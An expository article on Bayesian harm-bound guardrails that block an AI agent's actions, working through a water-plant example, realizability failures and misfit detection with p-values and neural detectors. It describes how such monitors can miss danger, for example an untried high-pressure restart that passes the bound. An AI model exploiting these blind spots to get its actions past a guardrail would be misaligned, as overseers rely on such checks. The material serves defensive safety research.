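# Decision rules that refuse actions when every sampled hypothesis fits the observations poorly

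## How a cautious harm estimator works, and why it cannot see that all its hypotheses are wrong

A guardrail is a rule that checks each action an AI system proposes and either allows or blocks it. Some guardrails use a list of forbidden actions. Others use a separate system, the harm estimator, to estimate the probability that the action would cause a specified harm, and block the action if that probability is above a fixed harm threshold $C$. Blocking an action is called refusal, or sometimes abstention or rejection in the literature.

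The true probability of harm is unknown, so a cautious harm estimator considers a set of hypotheses about how its observations came about. Several hypotheses can fit the observations and still disagree about what an action would do, so the estimator takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible hypothesis gives. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published by the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions this estimate is, with a stated probability, at least as high as the true one. The most important assumption is that the set includes the true hypothesis. If it doesn't, the estimator may give a low probability of harm for a dangerous action, and nothing in its output will reveal the error. Some decision rules therefore also measure how poorly even the best hypothesis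 fits the observations, and become more cautious when the fit is poor.

### Hypotheses, weights and samplers

An AI agent that runs a water plant might propose restarting a pump, which could burst a main. A *hypothesis*, which Bengio and colleagues call a "theory", is one possible account of how the plant's log is produced. It must give a probability to any log the plant might produce, and it also predicts the harm from a restart. One hypothesis might be that pressure surges are unconnected accidents, and another that they are linked to the temperature of the water.

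Each hypothesis starts with a *prior*, the weight it carries before anyone looks at the log. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gave to the log that the plant then actually produced. Bayes's rule multiplies the two and rescales the result:

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(i)\,P(D \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(D \mid j)}$$

Here $D$ stands for the observations and $i$ numbers the hypotheses. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the weight of hypothesis $i$ after the observations. The denominator serves only to make the weights sum to one. It is the same for every hypothesis, so it does not affect how they compare with each other.

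This sum is easy to compute for a handful of hypotheses. But there are astronomically many possible hypotheses about a whole plant, let alone an open-ended environment, so a real system would need a *sampler*, a procedure that draws hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues did not build one for such a setting. They list the problem as open and suggest amortized inference, which means training a neural network in advance so that it can draw hypotheses quickly when a decision comes up. In an August 2024 blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argued that such estimators can converge on the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. One of his co-authors, introducing the work on a forum under the paper's title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, anticipated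 the complaint that the hard part is obtaining the "oracle" that delivers the posterior and the harm probabilities, and agreed with it.

### The harm bound

Bengio and colleagues introduce the reasoning behind the bound by imagining a committee. Each member holds a different theory, all the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the member who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, that probability cannot be lower than the right member's. The rest of the mathematics accounts for some theories being more plausible than others.

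For independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution, the rule is to find the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and to use that hypothesis's harm probability as the estimate. Bengio and colleagues show that after some finite number of observations this estimate is at least the true probability of harm. Their proof uses a theorem of Joseph Doob, which implies that the true hypothesis eventually has more posterior weight than any other, provided that it has a positive prior and the set of hypotheses is countable. After that point, another hypothesis can have the largest product only if it gives a higher harm probability than the true one. The theorem gives no way to compute how many observations are enough, so an operator never knows whether there have been enough.

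An agent's observations are rarely independent, since what it does today changes what it sees tomorrow. Without independence, the true hypothesis may not end up with the highest posterior weight, so the estimator uses a different construction, the *cautious set*. It sorts the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, and admits each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ahead of it. With $\alpha = 1$ only the first hypothesis gets in, and smaller values admit more. The harm bound is the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set gives.

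Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior of the true hypothesis and $\delta$ the acceptable failure probability. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the harm bound is at least the true harm probability for every action and at every moment of an unlimited run. This guarantee is strong because $\delta$ limits the probability that the bound ever fails during the run, whereas a weaker guarantee would let the failure probability accumulate from decision to decision.

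Taking a maximum also helps when more data would not. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis in which the harm variable records actual harm with one in which it records the harm that instruments report. While the instruments work, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. With $\alpha$ small enough, both very probably stay in the cautious set. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the instruments as a harm, the guardrail can block tampering before it has ever happened.

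### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The estimator has only four hypotheses about the water plant, each with a prior of 0.25. The proposed action is to restart the pump, $\alpha$ is 0.04, and the harm threshold $C$ is 0.02.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the log | Posterior weight | Weight needed to enter the cautious set | Probability of harm from the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
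| 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

All four hypotheses enter the cautious set, the fourth only barely. The harm bound is therefore 0.010, half the threshold, and the restart goes ahead. This bound is between four and five times the weighted average of the harm probabilities, which is 0.0022. The bound depends a good deal on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.06, the fourth hypothesis would drop out and the bound would fall to 0.004.

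In this case the theorem requires $0.04 < \delta \times 0.25$, so $\delta$ must exceed 0.16, and the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is just below 84%. This assumes realizability, meaning that one of the four hypotheses is true. To guarantee 99%, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0025. With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, it would have to be below 0.00001, and the set of hypotheses kept with an $\alpha$ that small will usually include one under which the restart is dangerous.

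The figure of 0.16 depends on the prior. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/4, so the reciprocal of its weight starts at 4. Bengio and colleagues show that if the true hypothesis generates the data, this reciprocal does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 25, which corresponds to a weight of 0.04, is at most 4/25, or 0.16. So with probability at least 84%, the true hypothesis's weight stays above $\alpha$ throughout, which is enough to keep it in the cautious set. The maximum over that set is then at least as high as the true hypothesis's own estimate of harm.

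If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, the reciprocal starts at infinity, so the inequality is vacuous and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. More data cannot fix this. Bayes's rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so the posterior stays at zero however well the hypothesis predicts the log. Leaving the hypothesis out of the set altogether has the same effect.

The authors also prove a weaker bound for dependent data that needs no cautious set. It is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by $\delta\,P(i^*)$. In the example the largest product is 0.0006. At $\delta = 0.16$ the bound is 0.015, and the restart still passes. At $\delta = 0.01$ it is 0.24, twelve times the threshold. The authors note that the division can push the bound far above 1, where it no longer constrains a probability. Like the stronger bound, this one requires a positive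 prior on the truth.

### One in a million, four times over

Suppose the log gains one entry, a pressure pattern with a probability of one in a million under each of the four hypotheses. Every likelihood in the table shrinks by a factor of a million, so the likelihood of Hypothesis 1 falls from 0.010 to 0.00000001.

The posterior weights are still 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, because the factor of one in a million appears in the numerator of Bayes's rule and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. If the harm predictions for the restart are also unchanged, the same four hypotheses enter the cautious set, the bound is 0.010 and the pump restarts. The decision is the same even though all the available hypotheses had practically ruled out the event. The poor fit shows up only in the denominator, which dropped from 0.005 to 0.000000005, and the calculation uses the denominator only to normalize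 the weights.

What happened in one step here happens gradually in general. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe how the posterior behaves when none of the hypotheses is true. Let $d_i$ be the relative entropy per observation between the real source of the data and hypothesis $i$, in nats; roughly, it is the average amount of log-probability per observation that the hypothesis loses to the truth. Let $d^*$ be the smallest such value in the stock. After $n$ observations, under fairly mild conditions, the weights behave approximately as

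$$P(i \mid D) \approx P(i)\,e^{-n(d_i - d^*)}$$

The weights depend only on the difference $d_i - d^*$. A set of hypotheses whose best two lie 0.1 and 0.2 nats from the truth therefore produces the same pattern of weights, and the same growing confidence in the leader, as a set whose best two lie 5.1 and 5.2 nats away. In the second set, even the leader describes the world very poorly, but the weights don't reflect this because $d^*$ has been subtracted.

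A confident posterior is not evidence of a good fit. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only hypotheses with any prior weight are that it favours heads by some fixed amount and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. If the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 70% and 30%, the swings come early. After a hundred tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten in over a third of runs, and a difference of ten gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for a false hypothesis.

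Gelman and Shalizi are sceptical of fixing this by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed hypotheses is true", to the water plant's four. The catch-all would need its own likelihood, and even if someone could calculate one, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. With a fixed set of hypotheses, the weights carry information only about relative fit, so the guardrail must get information about absolute fit some other way.

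A low likelihood does not by itself show that a hypothesis fits the observations poorly. If a sensor has a million equally likely readings, each reading has a one-in-a-million probability even when the hypothesis is correct. A likelihood is informative only when compared with the value we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

Statisticians get that comparison from a *posterior predictive check*. They draw a hypothesis in proportion to its posterior weight, use it to simulate a log of the same size as the real one, and repeat this many times. They then compare the real log with the simulated ones on a feature that matters, such as the largest pressure drop. If the real value lies far outside the range of the simulated values, the fitted hypotheses fail to reproduce something that happened. Gelman and Shalizi express the result as a p-value, the probability that a simulated log exceeds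 the real one on the chosen feature. A very low p-value means that the real log would be very unusual if the fitted hypotheses were right. In the running example, the feature could be the likelihood with its sign reversed, so that a high value means poor fit. If simulated logs typically have a likelihood near 0.005 and the real one has a likelihood of five in a billion, the check shows that something is wrong with all four hypotheses, and nobody has to propose a fifth to find this out.

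Gelman and Shalizi's own work on American voting is a typical example of this procedure. Their first model gave each state its own level of Republican support and assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey averages showed that the model did not fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the posterior probability that either model was true. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a later guide to applied practice, there is no general rule for when a failed check requires a change to the model. An automated guardrail that acts on a misfit signal needs such a rule, in the form of a misfit threshold or a formula, so its designers have to get one from another source.

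### Whether anyone could verify realizability

Realizability would be less troubling if one could confirm it before switching the guardrail on. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the harm bound, states most bluntly that one cannot. It argues that confirming that the stock of hypotheses contains a correct one would require showing that the system models the world correctly wherever harm is at stake. But an adequate world model is most of what the guarantee was meant to provide, so anyone who could verify one would hardly need the bound. The commentary is a weak source, an unsigned draft that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against machine-written text. It asserts the circularity more than it proves it, though better work supports the separate parts of the argument.

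*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example from reinforcement learning, the field in which systems learn from rewards. In one world, there are two equally common situations, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In another world, there is a single situation, and a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The learner cannot tell the first world's two situations apart, so the data look the same to it in both worlds. Its only hypothesis, that the expected reward is 0.5, is exactly right in the second world but wrong about every case in the first. Jiang's example concerns predicting rewards, and applying it to harm bounds is an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one. Four hypotheses that ignore a pipe's age could match the overall rate of bursts perfectly and still be badly wrong about the oldest pipe in the plant.

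Whether or not anyone can test realizability, there are also reasons to expect it to fail. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include a fully detailed model of the reasoner, so it would have to be at least as big as the reasoner that holds it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar argument about capacity, which an environment necessarily has more of than any agent inside it. Even a very broad class of hypotheses can exclude the true environment when that environment contains other reasoners. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no one could run, considers essentially every environment that a computer program could generate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the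 environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is no longer in that class, and results that assume it is do not apply.

Demski and Garrabrant note that, even without realizability, a Bayesian forecaster's total log-loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its stock by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. For the four equally weighted hypotheses, that is about 1.4 nats over the entire run. But this bound only compares the forecaster with its own hypotheses, so if all four predict badly, the forecaster can too. Their list of what can go wrong includes miscalibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and bad estimates of quantities that nobody observes directly, which often include the probability that a restart bursts the main.

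The paper that derives the harm bound acknowledges that assuming the true hypothesis is in the stock is a limitation, and it suggests two ways to loosen that assumption. The first is for independent data, where the true hypothesis can be replaced by the hypotheses in the stock with the smallest relative entropy to it. According to the paper, the posterior will then concentrate on those. Some guarantee therefore remains when realizability fails, but it does not save the harm bound. With a single closest hypothesis in place of the true one, the earlier proof shows only that the bound eventually covers the harm probability given by that closest hypothesis. Closeness here means predicting the observations well on average, and a hypothesis can do that over years of routine readings while predicting the rare harmful event very badly. The second suggestion, listed as an open problem, is to derive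 bounds from partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that no single hypothesis has to describe everything. The paper offers no theorem for this.

Bengio's blog post describes the requirement as "a sufficiently broad prior". Breadth surely helps, but spreading the prior over more hypotheses leaves less probability for the true one and forces $\alpha$ down. More computing power brings the sampler closer to the posterior over the hypotheses in the stock, but it doesn't correct the stock, which is where the fault lies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a later safety argument that is also relative to the posterior. They accept that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and they leave open whether it accounts for the relevant hazards.

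The circularity objection therefore looks right about *verifying* realizability, at least for systems that act in the open world, but it has much less force against looking for signs that realizability has failed. We can notice that four inadequate models of the water plant keep assigning almost no probability to its actual behaviour without having an adequate model ourselves. Failing such a check is more informative than passing it. Gelman and Shalizi stress that passing shows only that one aspect of the data would be unsurprising if the model were true, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely a false model would have been to fail. Still, in the one-in-a-million case, failed checks give a guardrail evidence of a problem that the posterior alone does not provide.

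The system could respond to the poor fit in three ways when deciding whether to restart the pump. It could raise the harm bound from 0.010 as the fit gets worse, so that the bound eventually crosses the threshold of 0.02. It could refuse the restart once the misfit signal passes a set level, regardless of the harm bound. Or it could ask a human, who may know something about the plant that none of the four hypotheses includes.

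## What a misfit signal says and what it leaves open

All three responses need a number for how badly the hypotheses fit. One candidate is the p-value of the predictive check. Another starts from *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the weighted hypotheses assigned in advance to the plant's actual behavior. A probability of 0.005 gives a loss of 5.3 nats, and five in a billion gives 19.1. If plant logs simulated from the hypotheses typically have a loss of about 5.3 nats, then 13.8 of the strange pressure pattern's 19.1 nats are excess loss that the hypotheses cannot account for.

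For a log that grows entry by entry, the signal can be the average excess:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[-\log q_t(x_t) - H(q_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is entry $t$, $q_t$ is the combined forecast of the hypotheses just before the entry arrives, and $H(q_t)$ is the average loss if the entry were drawn from $q_t$.

Suppose the hypotheses are slightly wrong in a way no operator would care about. As the log grows, evidence of some error accumulates and the p-value of a sensitive check falls towards zero, while the average excess $m$ settles at a small constant. A low p-value is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but $m$ comes closer to measuring the size of the error.

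The misfit signal $m$ is an imperfect measure of whether the hypotheses are wrong. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), a study of statistical programs written by language models, proves that on held-out data the gap in average log loss between a model and the true distribution converges to the relative entropy between them, which is above zero whenever the model is wrong. A plant operator doesn't know the true distribution, so $m$ instead uses the loss that would be normal if the hypotheses were right, which can hide an error. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the only hypothesis is that it is fair, every toss has a log loss of 0.693 nats, whether it lands heads or tails. A fair coin would give the same loss, so $m$ stays at zero however many tosses are observed. The relative entropy is 0.368 nats per toss, and a check that counted heads would probably show that the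 hypothesis is wrong within about twenty tosses. A guardrail should therefore run more than one check.

### Why p-values need calibrating

With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail with adequate hypotheses would raise the alarm 5% of the time only if the p-value is *uniform*, meaning that it falls below any level $u$ with probability $u$. Posterior predictive p-values usually aren't uniform, even when the hypotheses are right. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, trace this to a double use of the data. Updating on the log moves the posterior towards it, and the check then measures how surprising the log is under that same posterior.

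Their simplest example has an exact formula. An instrument takes ten readings of an unknown level, each with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the level is a bell curve centred on zero, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the check measures how far the average reading lies from the level. The p-value is usually between 0.25 and its maximum of 0.515. The formula implies that the average reading must lie more than nine units from zero for the p-value to fall below 0.05, although even a distance of three would be very unusual under the prior, so an alarm set at 0.05 would almost never go off. With more readings or a vaguer prior, the p-value tends to one half whatever the instrument shows.

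Hjort and colleagues calibrate the p-value by running the whole procedure on simulated logs. They draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate a log from it, compute the posterior and the p-value for that log, and repeat. The calibrated p-value is the share of simulated logs whose p-value is no higher than the real log's. It is uniform by construction, but only on average over the prior. Exact calibration under every hypothesis at once is generally unachievable, according to *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025).

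Calibrating the p-value requires computing a new posterior for every simulated log. *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values* (2023) suggests starting with 50 to 100 simulated logs, but with that many, a threshold of 0.05 depends on only the few most extreme ones. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that takes much less computation, in which one hypothesis is drawn from the posterior and the log is tested against only that hypothesis. For continuous statistics, the resulting p-value is exactly uniform.

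Calibration corrects the threshold, but it can't make an insensitive check sensitive, because it rescales the p-values without changing their order. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes a case where the calibrated p-value is uniform whether the data come from a bell curve or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values. The paper argues for checking models on data that weren't used to fit them. A guardrail gets such data automatically, since it can score each new entry against a forecast made before the entry arrived, as $m$ does.

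### Four causes of a poor fit

Suppose a well-calibrated alarm sounds at the water plant. The log may be a fluke, because even a true hypothesis produces a log that fits this poorly one time in a thousand. The operator tests this by repeating the check on entries recorded after the alarm. If the fit is back to normal, the guardrail can keep running as before, without removing the odd entries from the log.

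A faulty instrument can also cause a misfit. A gauge that sticks at its last value produces patterns that no hypothesis about water will predict. New readings from the same gauge will fail the same check, so someone has to audit the data, for example by comparing the gauge with a second one or looking for a change of units. If the gauge is at fault, the operator repairs it and recomputes the posterior without the bad entries. Designers can also allow for such faults in advance. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for training neural samplers, mentions simulating outliers during training, which makes the sampler more resistant to corrupted data but somewhat less accurate.

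The sampler may also have missed a good hypothesis that it could have represented. A failed check looks the same whether the sampler missed a good hypothesis or none exists, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) and *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) both warn. A slower and more exact sampler, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), can distinguish the two cases. MCMC moves from hypothesis to hypothesis, computing prior times likelihood, so that in the long run it visits each in proportion to its posterior weight. If it finds hypotheses that pass the check, the operator can use those draws for the current decision and retrain the network.

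A less demanding way to get a hint of misfit is to train several networks and compare their posteriors. In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025), networks that had done about equally well on simulated data gave noticeably different posteriors for the same real observation, a sign that the observation was unlike anything in their training simulations.

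Some sampler faults produce no misfit signal. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, points out that a posterior that has collapsed onto the best-fitting hypothesis might pass a predictive check perfectly. If a sampler returned only Hypothesis 1, its samples would fit the plant's original log well, but the harm bound would drop from 0.010 to 0.001.

If the true hypothesis lies outside the class, no sampler can find it. Operators will mostly infer this by elimination, when new entries show the same misfit, the audit finds no problems, and MCMC finds no hypothesis that fits better. They can test it directly by extending the class, perhaps with hypotheses in which the age of a pipe matters, and seeing whether the additions predict fresh entries well enough to pass the check. The test needs fresh entries because a richer class nearly always contains a hypothesis that fits the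 old ones better.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for the same problem without inventing a new hypothesis. Alongside the posterior weights, the method computes a second set, chosen so that the weighted mixture of hypotheses predicts as well as possible. If one hypothesis is true, both sets of weights should concentrate on it as data accumulate. If none is, a mixture may predict better than any single hypothesis, and the predictive weights then stay spread out. That spread can reveal that the hypothesis class is inadequate, but it doesn't supply the missing hypothesis. Finding one may take months, and the guardrail needs a rule for decisions in the meantime.

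A wrong hypothesis class can also make the sampler inaccurate. According to *BayesFlow 2*, MCMC that has converged returns the posterior for the assumed hypotheses even if they are all false, whereas a neural network's output may deviate from that posterior when the real data don't resemble its training simulations. A guardrail using such a network could then lack the true hypothesis and also assign the wrong weights to the ones it has, so that even its cautious set is wrong.

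### Escalating to a slower sampler

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) give a fixed procedure for switching to a slower sampler. They first train a network on simulated data sets and test it on others whose true parameter values they know. If its posteriors fail this test, they retrain it before using any real data.

In Step 1, the network almost instantly draws 2,000 sets of parameter values for each real data set. The procedure compresses the data set into a few summary numbers and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the average of 10,000 training simulations, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the summaries. It accepts the draws unless this distance is greater than that of 95% of the simulations.

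Step 2 tries to correct the rejected draws by reweighting them. Each draw's weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability density that the network gave it, which gives more weight to draws that the network produces too rarely. This fails when a few draws carry nearly all the weight. A diagnostic called Pareto-$\hat{k}$ measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is, and the procedure accepts the corrected draws if $\hat{k}$ is at most 0.7.

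Step 3 runs MCMC on whatever remains, using 2,048 parallel chains that start from the network's draws and take 200 warm-up steps. The procedure accepts the result if nested $\hat{R}$, a convergence measure, is below 1.01. Otherwise, Li and colleagues advise running the chains for longer, trying another sampler or revising the model.

| Problem | Data sets | Accepted in Step 1 | Accepted in Step 2 | Accepted in Step 3 | Unresolved |
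|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values (simulated) | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes (simulated) | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decision times | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

Step 1 rejects some data sets by chance alone. Li and colleagues simulated the yes-or-no data sets from the same distribution as the training data, and Step 1 still rejected 4.8% of them. It rejected 15% of the mouse data sets, 10% of the human ones, and 48% of the extreme-value ones, where the test data came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. Across all four problems, the procedure took about half a day of computing, compared with an estimated ten days for running MCMC on everything.

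Passing Step 3 shows only that the draws represent the posterior, not that any hypothesis fits the observations well. A guardrail that copied this procedure and cleared the alarm once MCMC converged would ignore the evidence that triggered the alarm. It should instead rerun the predictive check on the MCMC draws and treat a second failure as evidence against the hypothesis class.

The later steps need a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, which excludes hypotheses that exist only as simulation programs. Step 3 also took between 4 and 57 seconds per accepted data set, which is fast enough for a pump but too slow for an agent that acts several times a second.

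### What detectors have caught and missed

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress data sets into summaries that follow a standard normal distribution when the data are simulated. Their misfit signal is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the summaries of real and simulated data.

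One experiment used a model of human reaction times and compared the network's posterior with the one MCMC gave for the same model. The median discrepancy was 0.25 on clean data. It rose to 2.66 when fast guesses made up 10% of the responses, and to 0.55 with very slow responses instead. The misfit signal was 0.45 on clean data, 2.68 with fast guesses and 1.18 with slow responses. The signal was therefore higher when the discrepancy was larger, and an operator normally couldn't observe that discrepancy without running MCMC.

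Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany against simulated data from three altered versions, each with one component removed. The test detected the alterations 63%, 79% and 99.8% of the time from a single time series, and nearly always from five. It found no misfit in the real German data, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong, because the same test missed one of the altered versions in over a third of single-series trials.

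Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, object that the maximum mean discrepancy is a noisy signal without many independent data sets, which are rarely available in a pandemic. They wouldn't be available from a single water plant either. The paper instead trains a network to estimate the denominator of Bayes's rule, and compares the estimate for the real data with the estimates for simulated data.

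On 1,000 simulated outbreaks in a population of 100, observed over ten time steps, the test rejected the true model 3.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. It rejected each of two models with basic errors about how a disease spreads only 42% of the time: one in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected, and one in which nobody recovers.

A threshold can miss small faults even when a system has a remedy available. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar test to decide when to apply a correction, and the correction was not applied when contamination was too slight to trigger the test.

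### Misfit without danger, and danger without misfit

Suppose the plant's log also records the control room's temperature, and the building switches to a new heating schedule. All four hypotheses assumed the old schedule, so each now incurs an extra 3 nats of log loss per hour. They are all strictly false, but they predict water pressure as well as before. If the heating doesn't affect the pipes, the harm bound of 0.010 is also as trustworthy as before. A rule that refused actions based on total log loss would block the restart unnecessarily.

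Schmitt and colleagues ran a simple experiment in which networks estimated the two means of two-dimensional data. A network with only two summary numbers, just enough for the task, did not detect when the data had the wrong spread or contained foreign noise, but its estimates were hardly less accurate. A network with four summary numbers detected both problems but made larger errors. A signal can therefore miss a misfit that hardly affects the estimates, and making it more sensitive isn't necessarily an improvement.

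Hjort and colleagues recommend checking the aspects of a model that are crucial for the main conclusions. At the plant, that would mean scoring the pressure readings and leaving out the control room's temperature. This is sensible, but it relies on the designers knowing which variables are relevant to harm. An odd room temperature, for example, could be the first sign of a failing power supply.

The opposite error is worse because nothing draws attention to it. In 1971, influenza infected 273 of the 284 inhabitants of the island of Tristan da Cunha, and 92 of them fell ill twice. Chatha and colleagues fitted seven models to the daily case counts, including one in which nobody can catch the disease twice. Their misfit test did not reject that model, even at a threshold of 0.1. They suggest that noise or the dimensionality of the data may have weakened the test. A decision about letting recovered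 islanders nurse the sick would also depend on *who* fell ill, which daily counts don't record.

Comparing the models worked better. Bayes factors, which are ratios of the data's probability under different models, counted strongly against the model without reinfection, but Chatha and colleagues could calculate them only because they had other models to compare it with. Prediction error alone can even favour the wrong model. In their simulated outbreaks, the model in which infection risk does not depend on the number of infected people had an average error of 0.085, against 0.163 for the true model, and choosing the model with the lowest error would have selected it in 90% of trials.

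Even a perfectly sensitive test can miss an error about an action that nobody has tried. Suppose the plant's operators have always lowered the pressure below 4 bar before restarting the pump, and in all four hypotheses the risk of a restart doesn't depend on pressure. The hypotheses fit the log perfectly and $m$ is close to zero. The AI agent then proposes a restart at 7 bar, where the true probability of bursting a main is 0.2. The harm bound is still 0.010, so the guardrail allows the restart.

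As long as nobody restarts the pump at high pressure, a plant produces the same logs whether doing so is safe or dangerous. Any number the guardrail computes from the log alone therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so a better check of the log would not have helped. Including a hypothesis in which pressure matters could have raised the harm bound. Without one, the guardrail could still measure how far the proposed action is from every action in the log, and treat 7 bar as unfamiliar however well the hypotheses fit.

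## Raising the harm bound when the fit is poor

A guardrail that raises its harm bound as the fit gets worse can keep its existing rule for blocking actions and needs only a way to calculate the increase. To block the restart, the bound has to rise from 0.010 to above 0.02. Designers could raise the bound by adding a catch-all hypothesis with an assumed harm, by allowing each hypothesis's harm prediction to be wrong by a set amount, or by weakening the influence of the data on the posterior weights. These methods come from statistics and economics, so applying them to a harm bound is an extrapolation. They differ widely in how far they can raise it.

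### A catch-all hypothesis

Suppose the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the four is true", has posterior weight $e$, and the designers assume that if it is right, the restart causes harm with probability $h_0$. The raised bound is

$$B = e\,h_0 + (1-e)\times 0.010$$

Peter Huber used mixtures like this in the 1960s to study data in which a small fraction of the observations come from an unknown source. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, applied the idea to priors and studied how far the posterior probability of an event can range. In the notation of Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, the class of mixtures is

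$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,q \;:\; q \in \mathcal{Q}\}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the suspected share of error and $q$ is a contaminant from some class $\mathcal{Q}$. If $q$ could be anything, the worst choice would make harm certain, which corresponds to $h_0 = 1$. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict $\mathcal{Q}$, for example to distributions with a single peak. Setting $h_0$ below 1 is the same kind of restriction. The catch-all differs from a contaminated prior over the four existing hypotheses, which would only move weight among them and so could never raise the bound above 0.010.

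The weight $e$ has to come from the misfit signal. Gelman and Shalizi objected that a catch-all has no likelihood, so Bayes's rule cannot update it. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) offer a partial workaround by bounding how strongly a p-value can count against a hypothesis, without specifying an alternative in detail.

If the four hypotheses are adequate, a valid p-value is uniform, so its density is 1 everywhere. If they are not, small p-values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues represent this with the densities $\xi p^{\xi-1}$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and pick the $\xi$ that makes the observed p-value most probable. The result is an upper limit on the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the hypotheses are inadequate:

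$$\text{Bayes factor} \le \frac{1}{2.718\;p\,\ln(1/p)} \qquad \text{for } p < 0.368$$

At $p = 0.001$ the limit is about 53. If the catch-all starts with a prior weight of 1%, its prior odds are 1 to 99, and a factor of 53 raises them to about 0.54 to 1, so its posterior weight is at most 0.35. The table repeats the calculation for other p-values. Its last column gives the *break-even* $h_0$, above which the guardrail refuses.

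| p-value | Bayes factor, at most | Catch-all weight, at most | Bound if $h_0 = 0.02$ | Bound if $h_0 = 1$ | Break-even $h_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.024 | 0.0102 | 0.034 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.075 | 0.0107 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 0.12 | 0.0112 | 0.13 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 53 | 0.35 | 0.0135 | 0.36 | 0.039 |

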